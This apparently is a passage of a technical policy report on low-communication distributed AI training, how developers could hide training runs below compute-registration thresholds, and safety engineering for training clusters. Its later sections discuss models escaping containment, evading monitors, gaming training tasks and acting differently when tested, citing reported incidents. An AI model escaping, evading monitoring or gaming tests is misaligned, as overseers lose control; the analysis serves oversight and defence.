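In the simplest case, a single company owns all the sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained in several data centres. The main reason is electricity. The largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts, which few locations can supply. The company still controls every machine, so it can stop the run, and a regulator knows whom to ask.

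Several organisations can also pool their machines and admit only approved members. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 servers from approved contributors. In an open network, anyone with suitable hardware can join or leave during the run, and contributors are sometimes paid. Pluralis, a company that writes software for these networks, trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world.

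### How low-communication training works

Ordinary data parallelism needs fast links because the replicas average their gradients at every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps. One round works like this:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. Site m ends with weights θₘ.
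3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives the difference Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. Every site goes back to θ and applies Δ as if it were a gradient. This outer update gives the shared weights for the next round.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites finish with 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so the simplest outer update subtracts their mean, 0.07, to give 0.93, the average of the two results. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, because its developers found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

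For a model with 10 billion weights at 2 bytes each, an exchange involves 20 GB, or 160 gigabits. If a step takes 10 seconds, exchanging at every step requires

160 Gb / 10 s = 16 Gb/s,

while exchanging every 500 steps requires only

160 Gb / 5,000 s = 0.032 Gb/s = 32 Mb/s,

which many home connections can manage.

The example counts the data once, but in a ring all-reduce with many sites, each site sends nearly twice that amount and receives as much. The example also assumes that the sites keep training while they communicate. If they had to stop, each exchange at 32 Mb/s would take as long as the 500 steps, and the run would last twice as long. The model may also be worse than one trained the ordinary way, because the sites' weights diverge during 500 steps of separate training, and averaging them is not equivalent to ordinary training.

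Later methods deal with some of these problems. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues, which removes the pause and spreads the traffic evenly. But the slowest site still limits the speed of all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, removes this limit with a central program, the syncer, which collects fragments from the sites that are ready, combines them, and sends out the result. A site's contribution counts less if it has processed less text since its last update, and the syncer leaves out a failed site until it returns, much as Meta's cluster does with a missing replica.

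How long the syncer waits affects both the model's quality and how busy the chips stay. The Google team tested this with eight groups of chips that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the model averaged 54.4% on text benchmarks, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it went ahead with whichever group reported first, the chips were always busy, but the score fell to 51.4%. Adding a short grace period for the others raised the score to 55.3% and still kept the chips busy. Because the result depends on which updates arrive in time, Google logs the order of messages so it can replay the run. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* loosens the coordination further by letting sites agree only approximately, and has been tested on models with up to about a billion weights.

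Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used SparseLoCo, a method that divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site keeps the part it did not send and adds most of it to its next update.

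### The largest runs so far

| Model | Weights | Machines | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Approved contributors | 24.2% on MMLU, a knowledge test where guessing gives 25% |
| Google test model (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | Nearly equal scores in tests of related models |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs | Roughly level with Llama 2 70B, from 2023 |
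| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 rented A100 GPUs in five US data centres | Unknown, because the run stopped early |

Google has the best evidence on quality, because it trained matching models with DiLoCo methods and with ordinary data parallelism. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with data parallelism. The 12-billion-weight model trained over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional methods on the same links. An earlier Google study, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), found that DiLoCo beat data parallelism at 4 billion and 10 billion weights, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

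Covenant-72B is harder to judge because no matching model exists. It scored higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU (67.1% to 65.6%) but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% to 84.3%). Llama 2 trained on nearly twice as much text, but the two models also used different data and training recipes. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

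The run's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange updates, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. These figures also need some caution, because the connections were probably faster than the 110 Mb/s limit that Lidin and colleagues assume. At the stated compression, one update is about 2 GB, which would take well over two minutes to upload at that speed.

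Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, explains that requiring each participant to hold a whole model excludes almost everyone, since eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent. Orion instead split the layers over 16 single GPUs, with three copies of each part, and compressed the data passing between them 64-fold. It ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one data centre. But it processed only 1.1 billion tokens, while a common rule of about 20 tokens per weight calls for 2 trillion. At 9,000 tokens a second, processing 2 trillion would take seven years, so training a useful model would need far more machines. Another company, 0G, reports that its method, DiLoCoX, scales to 107 billion weights with "reasonable convergence", which is a weaker claim than equal quality.

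Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how large open networks could become. The networks' biggest training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power of a frontier model such as Grok 4. That computing power had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates the networks would catch up in roughly five years, but Epoch AI doubts that both trends will continue. It estimates that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on the size of the biggest volunteer computing project and the money invested in Bitcoin hardware. It thinks finding enough chips is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

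Adding participants also brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI calculates from Google's experiments that training at eight sites instead of one is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one cluster to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested this with close to 10,000 sites.

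### When participants can't be trusted

In an open network, a participant may be lazy, broken or hostile. Plain averaging does not protect against such Byzantine faults. If five participants report differences of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −96 for one weight, the mean is −18.4, so a single bad value reverses the update.

Robust averaging replaces the mean with a calculation that extreme values can't dominate. The median of the five numbers is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives 0.97. Both methods fail if attackers control enough participants, which one person may be able to do by registering under many names. Both can also discard honest contributions that look unusual, such as those from the only participant training on a rare language. An attacker who stays within the normal range can still push the model slightly in the same direction every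 round.

Covenant-72B used a simpler protection that scales each participant's update relative to the median size. This stops one huge update from dominating the average, but it doesn't limit the update's direction. With a mean of 17 contributors per round, one hostile contributor would still supply about 6% of the averaged update.

A program called a validator therefore also measured the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying a participant's update, and favoured updates that lowered it. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A participant who had copied someone else's work would show no extra improvement on their own assigned data and would receive a negative score. The validator tested only some participants in each round, but kept a running ranking of them all.

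A mean of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these updates went into the average. The run accepted at most 20 updates per round, and some submissions were poor but honest, so the difference doesn't measure cheating.

A loss check can catch useless work, but it is much worse at catching hidden behaviour. A participant could train on the assigned text and also teach the model to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its input. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, and the finished model could score well on benchmarks. The check also requires everyone to trust the validator.

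A stricter check would be to re-run a sample of the participants' training steps, as inspectors might for a declared run, but the mix of GPU types in an open network would make it hard to compare the results exactly.

Splitting a model's layers among strangers is riskier still, because text passes through many participants' machines and any one of them can corrupt all the later computation. In June 2025, Cruz's team opened a 15-billion-parameter run of this kind to the public, and it collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks. Orion-100B avoided this problem by using machines that the team had rented.

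### The dispute over oversight

Many proposals for governing AI depend on frontier training needing a large site that a government can find, inspect and shut down. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) says decentralised training "attacks this bottleneck directly", and presents this as an advantage. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that no part exceeds a reporting threshold, and that a true peer-to-peer network would have no obvious off-switch. Ansari cites Mueller's even more sceptical view that governing AI computation would require total control of distributed computing, and warns that large runs could become undetectable within a decade.

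Whether a dispersed training run can be stopped depends on its design. In Google's system, sites never wait for the syncer, so they would keep training separately if only the syncer were turned off. Google could still order each site to stop. Covenant-72B had no single owner, but its participants relied on the validator and exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service. A government could have interrupted the run by acting against the validator or Cloudflare, although participants would have kept their copies of the weights and might have restarted elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues note that no training network is yet fully decentralised.

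The opposing argument is that a developer who spreads training over distant sites still needs just as many chips. Large companies can adopt any useful method that small networks invent, and they have far more hardware to use it on. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain relevant. Frontier-scale training would still require billions of dollars and many people, both of which leave evidence.

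Both sides can be right because they are often discussing different models. A volunteer network may never match the largest companies but may still train a model that exceeds a fixed legal threshold. Epoch AI points out that such projects limit which models a government can regulate by watching large data centres.

### How much a hidden run would cost

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how far a well-funded developer could get while avoiding oversight. The study assumes that owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, as one proposed treaty would require, and that governments actively search for violations. The developer keeps every site below that limit, connects the sites at 100 Mb/s, and trains for up to two years.

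Rahman built a simulator that discounts the computation for each way in which dispersed training is less efficient:

useful compute = operations performed × η_H × η_comp × η_rep.

The first factor, η_H, covers the loss from letting each replica train alone for H steps. For a model with 250 billion weights and H = 50, it is about 1 − 0.05 × log₁₀ 50 ≈ 0.91. Compression causes little loss (η_comp = 0.99). Averaging many replicas usually causes the most, with η_rep ranging from 0.15 to 0.90. If the developer also splits the model between sites, a fourth factor covers the loss from compressing the data that passes between layers.

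Small sites have little memory, so the developer may have to train a smaller model on far more text than would be ideal, which wastes computation. The last column of the table also corrects for this waste. It shows how much computation a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model with well-planned training.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it comes from | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one cluster |
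|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Proposed treaty | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ |

In the middle row, the combined efficiency is 0.37, so the chips must perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to complete 10²⁵ useful ones. Dispersal roughly triples the cost, which would deter an ordinary business but perhaps not someone determined to avoid the law.

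Rahman concludes that dispersed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The study's figures support this less strongly than they support its conclusion about thresholds. The $3.8 billion run would produce a model equivalent to one trained efficiently with only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4. Rahman considers this correction for inefficiency too harsh for models that train on somewhat more text than is ideal, but here the excess is 51-fold.

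The estimates also extend far beyond the evidence. The experiments behind the main efficiency factors used at most 16 replicas and 16 billion weights. Covenant-72B, the largest real run that Rahman used as a check, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman acknowledges that some assumptions favor the evader, such as unlimited good training data and no delays from slow sites. But the conclusion for the lowest threshold is fairly secure, because an evader would need only two sites to reach it and the estimate involves little extrapolation.

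### Which countermeasures might work

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
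| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The registry would record who owns each chip. New chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from known servers, because a reply can't travel faster than light. Many existing chips can't do this, and a hidden run could mix old chips with new ones. The registry would have to be nearly complete to protect the lower thresholds. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and the 544 chips in the middle row above are about 0.003% of that.

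Whistleblowing has a similar limit. Rahman argues that a dispersed run needs more staff than a single cluster, any of whom might report it. The argument is convincing for 4,706 sites, but a small, loyal team could probably run two, and perhaps even 34. Evidence from chips, people and spending is therefore more likely to expose an attempt to reach the frontier than a run that only just exceeds a low threshold.

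The memory limit is Rahman's main new proposal. Existing and proposed rules define a reportable cluster by its speed alone, so a developer can choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed and fit a larger model at each site. Requiring registration above 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a hidden training run at the EU threshold by about 50%. The developer would also need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, which would make the other countermeasures more effective.

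### Bandwidth caps and limits on links between chips

Rahman calls bandwidth caps "likely ineffective" in the text but rates them highly against private groups in the table. The simulator helps explain the difference. Cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 Mb/s would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But inspectors don't know where the hidden sites are, so a government would have to slow everyone's internet. The average American connection downloads at 310 Mb/s, and anyone who can afford the chips can afford a good connection.

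Scher and Thiergart propose limiting something else, the links between groups of chips in data centres that inspectors already know about. Rahman's objection about finding the sites doesn't apply there, and other internet users would notice nothing. But low-communication training weakens this proposal too. With Covenant-72B's compression, an update for a model with 100 billion weights would take under five minutes to send over a 10 MB/s link, instead of more than five hours, and the groups would need to send one only every 30 steps. (Receiving the other groups' updates would take longer.)

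An effective limit would therefore have to be much lower, close to the speed a group needs to serve text to users, which is about 0.4 MB/s. At that speed, sending the same update would take nearly two hours. This would slow training severely, but groups could partly compensate by exchanging updates less often.

Some proposed limits on communication between chips are far too high to prevent training across distant sites. Ansari describes a proposal to restrict chips to 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) outside an approved group, but Google trained its 12-billion-weight model between regions on 2 to 5 Gb/s. Rahman suggests that restricting fast communication to approved groups would block the exchanges DiLoCo depends on, but a limit of 1 GB/s plainly would not. Ansari finds no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing, and considers limits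 built into the chips themselves speculative.

Because many modest data centres could act as one, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. For the same reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, and Rahman agrees. A link limit can restrict only the chips that inspectors have found, so they also need a registry to show that few chips are missing.

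## Engineering practices that make a system safe as well as reliable

A registry, a link limit or a stop switch can work exactly as specified and still fail to prevent harm, so engineers treat reliability and safety as different properties. *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by Nancy Leveson, defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking toxic material is reliable but unsafe.

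Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal for that design. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the legs and the software both worked as designed and the mistake lay in how they interacted.

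Anthropic's problems in August 2025 arose partly because a routine change to load balancing made an existing routing bug far more common. The change itself was not defective.

### Where reliability and safety pull apart

Leveson also argues that safety and reliability can conflict, for example when a system must either retreat to a safe state or carry on with a higher risk of an accident. The three examples below show how such conflicts can arise in AI clusters. They are invented, though parts of them resemble real events.

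Recovery software may restart a job that someone meant to stop. The Meta job that kept returning to the queue was a crash loop, not an ignored stop order. The scheduler should record why each job ended, so that it can restart jobs that crashed but leave a job that someone stopped until a named person releases it.

Failover, which moves work to a backup when the main system breaks, may bypass a safety check. Suppose a filter for dangerous requests crashes and the router sends traffic to spare servers that have no filter. Customers see no interruption, so the operator's availability figures show no problem. OpenAI made the opposite choice for Control Room, which fails closed, meaning it stops rather than running without the check.

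Spare copies of the weights protect against loss but give thieves more places to steal them from. If each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a million, so more copies add almost no protection. But if each storage site has a 0.5% chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft is 1.5% with three sites and 5.8% with twelve. Copies inside one well-guarded cluster add less risk, because a thief has to get past the same defences to reach any of them. Backups at other sites add more, so the operator should encrypt them and keep the keys elsewhere.

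Adding spare parts is therefore a poor general strategy for safety. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) finds it more effective to eliminate a hazard or make it much less likely by other means, such as removing unnecessary complexity or adding interlocks. Disconnecting a research cluster from the internet is one such measure.

### Staged releases and rollback

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users, compares it with the old version, and expands the release only if the comparison looks good. This limits how many people a bad change can reach. Both versions should run at the same time on randomly assigned conversations, since users ask different things on different days.

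Detecting a small difference between the old and new versions takes a lot of traffic. Suppose 1.0% of the old version's tool calls have the wrong format and 1.2% of the new version's do. With 1,000 tool calls from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.47 percentage points, which is too large to detect a 0.2-point increase reliably. With 100,000 from each, the standard error is about 0.047 points, and the increase is easy to detect.

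A staged release delays updates, including urgent security fixes, and requires engineers to run two versions at once. The evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic tried its updates on a small group of users in 2025, and three bugs still got through, partly because its quality scores were too noisy. A staged release also reveals harm only after some has occurred. That is acceptable for badly formatted tool calls but not for help with a weapon, so developers have to test for severe harms before the first stage.

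When a release goes wrong, the quickest fix is often to go back to the previous version, as ByteDance's ByteRobust does when a plain restart fails. Engineers can then look for the bug without leaving the faulty version running. To make this possible, they must keep the old version working with current checkpoints and data formats, and test that it does.

A rollback can remove a safeguard. If version 12 of an inference engine introduced a permission check and the operator returns to version 11 because of an unrelated bug, the check disappears. Operators can prevent this by setting a minimum version for every component that enforces a safety rule.

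Restoring the code does not undo what a model has already done. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its training systems to identify every later use of a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from its developer's intentions. Such a model may have generated training data or graded another model's answers. If it graded answers for three days, the developer may need to return the other model to a checkpoint saved before the grading began.

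### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers can test whether recovery works by causing faults deliberately. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) describes a test system that kills one or more training processes and records what happens to the rest. It covers seven ways of dividing the work among machines, eight recovery methods, and three crash patterns (one crash alone, two at once, and three at 30-second intervals). The researchers ran it on eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs.

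Without a recovery method, a single crash halted six of the eight set-ups tested, including ring all-reduce, pipeline parallelism and tensor parallelism. The other two kept going. In one, gossip training, each machine averages its weights only with its neighbours'. After one machine crashed, the remaining seven together processed 17.9% more examples per second than all eight had before, because the crashed machine's neighbours spent less time waiting. But the model learned no faster, so an operator who watched only throughput would have wrongly concluded that training had sped up.

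The six halted set-ups took about ten minutes to detect the crash because that is PyTorch's default timer setting. When the researchers set the timer to 30 seconds for ring all-reduce, detection took 30 seconds. An environment variable that seems from its name to control this timer had no effect, so an engineer could easily have set it and believed the problem solved.

Protective mechanisms also caused problems. Keeping copies in other machines' memory slowed training by between 3.7% and 176%, depending on how the work was divided. With ring all-reduce and a larger model, this method deadlocked training in all three attempts, before the researchers had injected any fault. Another method stored two spare copies to survive two simultaneous crashes, but training still halted because the machines could not re-form their communication group.

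The cheapest method in normal operation was not the fastest to recover. For a small model on ring all-reduce, saving to disk slowed training by 0.5% and restoring took about 155 milliseconds. Copies in memory slowed training by 3.8% and took about 17. The extra 3.3% is worth paying only if failures come more often than once every

0.138 s / 0.033 ≈ 4.2 s,

which is far more often than in any real cluster. A job that can't tolerate long pauses might still need the faster method.

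FailBench's recovery figures call for caution because most are calculated rather than observed. Aljbab and Barrak report 142 combinations of set-up, recovery method and crash pattern. They observed training recover or continue in ten and calculated the recovery figures for 123; the other nine could not work at all. In most set-ups, the timer killed the program before the recovery code could run. When the researchers separately timed how long saved data took to load, it took 20% to 120% longer than their formulas predicted. The finding that one crash halts most set-ups should hold on larger clusters, but the percentages may not.

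FailBench tests only crashes, not silent data corruption, slow machines or network partitions, so a good result is evidence of reliability but little evidence of safety. To test safety, an operator could cut the link between an inference engine and the permission service, or crash a content filter, and check that the system refuses requests.

Injecting faults into a real job uses machine time. When Meta killed one replica in its largest cluster, training stopped for nearly five minutes in total. At $3 per GPU-hour, idling 98,000 GPUs for that long costs about $23,000. That is a small expense compared with discovering in an emergency that recovery does not work.

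### Rehearsing a stop

An operator should also rehearse its whole stop procedure, from a simulated alert until the model generates its last token. A drill like this might have revealed before September that OpenAI's automatic stop would not work.

A few successes prove little. If n rehearsals all succeed, the highest failure rate still consistent with them at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For monthly rehearsals over a year, n is 12 and the limit is 22%, while for 300 rehearsals the limit is 1%. Operators can't surprise their staff 300 times a year, but they can automate the technical part of each rehearsal. A program that starts a small job every hour and orders it to stop would complete 300 trials in under two weeks. Staff need separate, less frequent exercises at different times of day, including nights and weekends. The machine time costs little, so the main drawbacks are interrupted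 work and the risk that staff begin to assume every alert is a drill.

### Analysing the control loop

Rehearsals test the failures that someone thought to include. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of looking for others before they happen. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that it covers unsafe interactions between components as well as component failures. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, lists four steps:

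1. Define the losses and hazards to avoid, and where the system ends and its environment begins.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives orders and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify the orders that could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe order, or missing order, could come about.

For the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* distinguishes four types of hazardous control action. The table applies them to an order to stop a job.

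| Type | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary order is not given | The monitoring raises an alert but the automatic stop never comes | Documented, September 2026 |
| An unsafe order is given | Staff stop the wrong job, which was monitoring the others | Constructed |
| The order comes too early or too late | Staff stop the run about two and a half hours after the alert | Documented, September 2026 |
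| Control ends too soon or lasts too long | Recovery software restarts the job under a new ID | Constructed |

The fourth step often reveals a false belief. Whoever controls a system acts on a mental model of its state, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. Leveson describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he could only assume that someone had closed them. Similarly, staff who see an alert may assume that the automatic stop has worked. They could check with a display that shows when each job last generated a token.

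STPA mainly requires time from experts, who have to repeat the analysis when the system changes. The September incident is easy to fit into the table afterwards, but that does not prove that analysts would have predicted it in August. Still, competent analysts should have asked what happens if the automatic stop fails, because that question is a basic part of the method.

### Specifying the protocol exactly

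Some errors depend on the order in which messages arrive, and ordinary tests rarely try enough orders. If two inference engines each take six steps, the steps can interleave in 924 ways. With three engines, the number is about 17 million. A formal specification describes a protocol's possible states, the steps between them, and the properties that must always hold. A program called a model checker can then explore every order of events, at least for a small version of the system.

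Suppose the required property is that no engine works on a job for more than 30 seconds after a stop order. Permissions last 30 seconds, so the design looks safe. But a model checker could find this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The engine asks for permission |
| 1 second | The service grants it, but the network delays the reply |
| 2 seconds | A researcher orders the job to stop |
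| 20 seconds | The reply arrives and the engine starts its 30-second timer |
| 50 seconds | The permission expires, 48 seconds after the order |

This is a flaw in the design, not a component failure, and starting the timer at the request fixes it. Let s be the time of the request, a the time when the service grants it, and t the time of a later stop order. The permission expires at s + 30, and because s ≤ a ≤ t, that can't be later than t + 30. This holds however slow the network is, provided that the engine's clock keeps accurate time.

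This example is made up, and a real protocol would take specialists much longer to specify. They would also have to update the specification whenever the design changed. A proof about the design covers only the engines in the specification, and it doesn't show that the code follows the design.

### Publishing what went wrong

A published postmortem lets other operators look for the same fault in their own systems, as Anthropic's account of its 2025 bugs did. It can also reveal that a problem is common. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations. Publication can expose a company to lawsuits and show attackers a weakness, so the company may have to withhold some details until its engineers have fixed the weakness.

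The causes listed in a postmortem affect what people repair. Leveson gives the example of an Airbus A300 that crashed near Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had led to a modification of the flight computers, but investigators had not labelled the computer problem a cause. The modification was therefore only recommended, and the airline postponed it. Similarly, if a postmortem on the September incident listed only the opening to the internet as a cause, the failed automatic stop could go unrepaired. A good postmortem lists every contributing condition and the person responsible for correcting each one.

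### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case brings this evidence together before someone approves a risky activity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines one as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share them. In September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea from deployment to training. It proposed documenting reinforcement-learning runs, ideally with a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star".

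A case for one run might look like this:

| Part | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Four more weeks of this run pose an acceptably low risk of serious harm outside the cluster |
| Argument | The model rarely tries to leave its restricted environment, the barriers block most attempts, and monitoring stops the rest in time |
| Evidence | Reviews of the training tasks, attempts by testers to break out, detection rates on planted incidents, and measured stop times |
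| Condition for withdrawal | Testers find a way through the barriers, or a rehearsed stop exceeds its limit |

The three parts of the argument correspond to the areas that OpenAI's guidelines cover: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, developers should use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions for later investigations.

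The guidelines are also meant to prevent a team from approving its own optimistic case. Another staff member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company should immediately carry out a plan to pause every affected run.

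As IT之家 describes the rule, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Taken literally, this would not have stopped the September run, because a staff member acknowledged that alert about three minutes after it appeared. The rule should instead pause a run unless someone shows within the time limit that the alert is false.

The main criticism of safety cases is that the method may not carry over to advanced AI. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system and specify the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider intended use rather than deliberate attacks. Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. OpenAI's incidents illustrate the difficulty, because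 a model that breaks into the computers running it has crossed the boundary on which the safety case depends.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can understate the risk, because the safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose a model attempts an escape in one episode in 1,000, the barriers fail in one attempt in 1,000, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected escape in ten million episodes, or ten in a run of 100 million. But a model capable enough to get through the barriers may also be able to avoid the monitor.

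OpenAI concedes part of the criticism, saying that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The best reply is that an incomplete analysis can still prevent accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers usually can't predict every scenario in a complex system but can prevent whole classes of them. A developer can establish whether a cluster has an internet connection, or how fast a job stops, without a theory of the model's motives, but it needs one to show that the model won't try to escape. If it can't show that, its safety case should depend on containment and on stopping the job. If the model may be able to defeat those measures too, the developer has no adequate safety case and should not continue the run.
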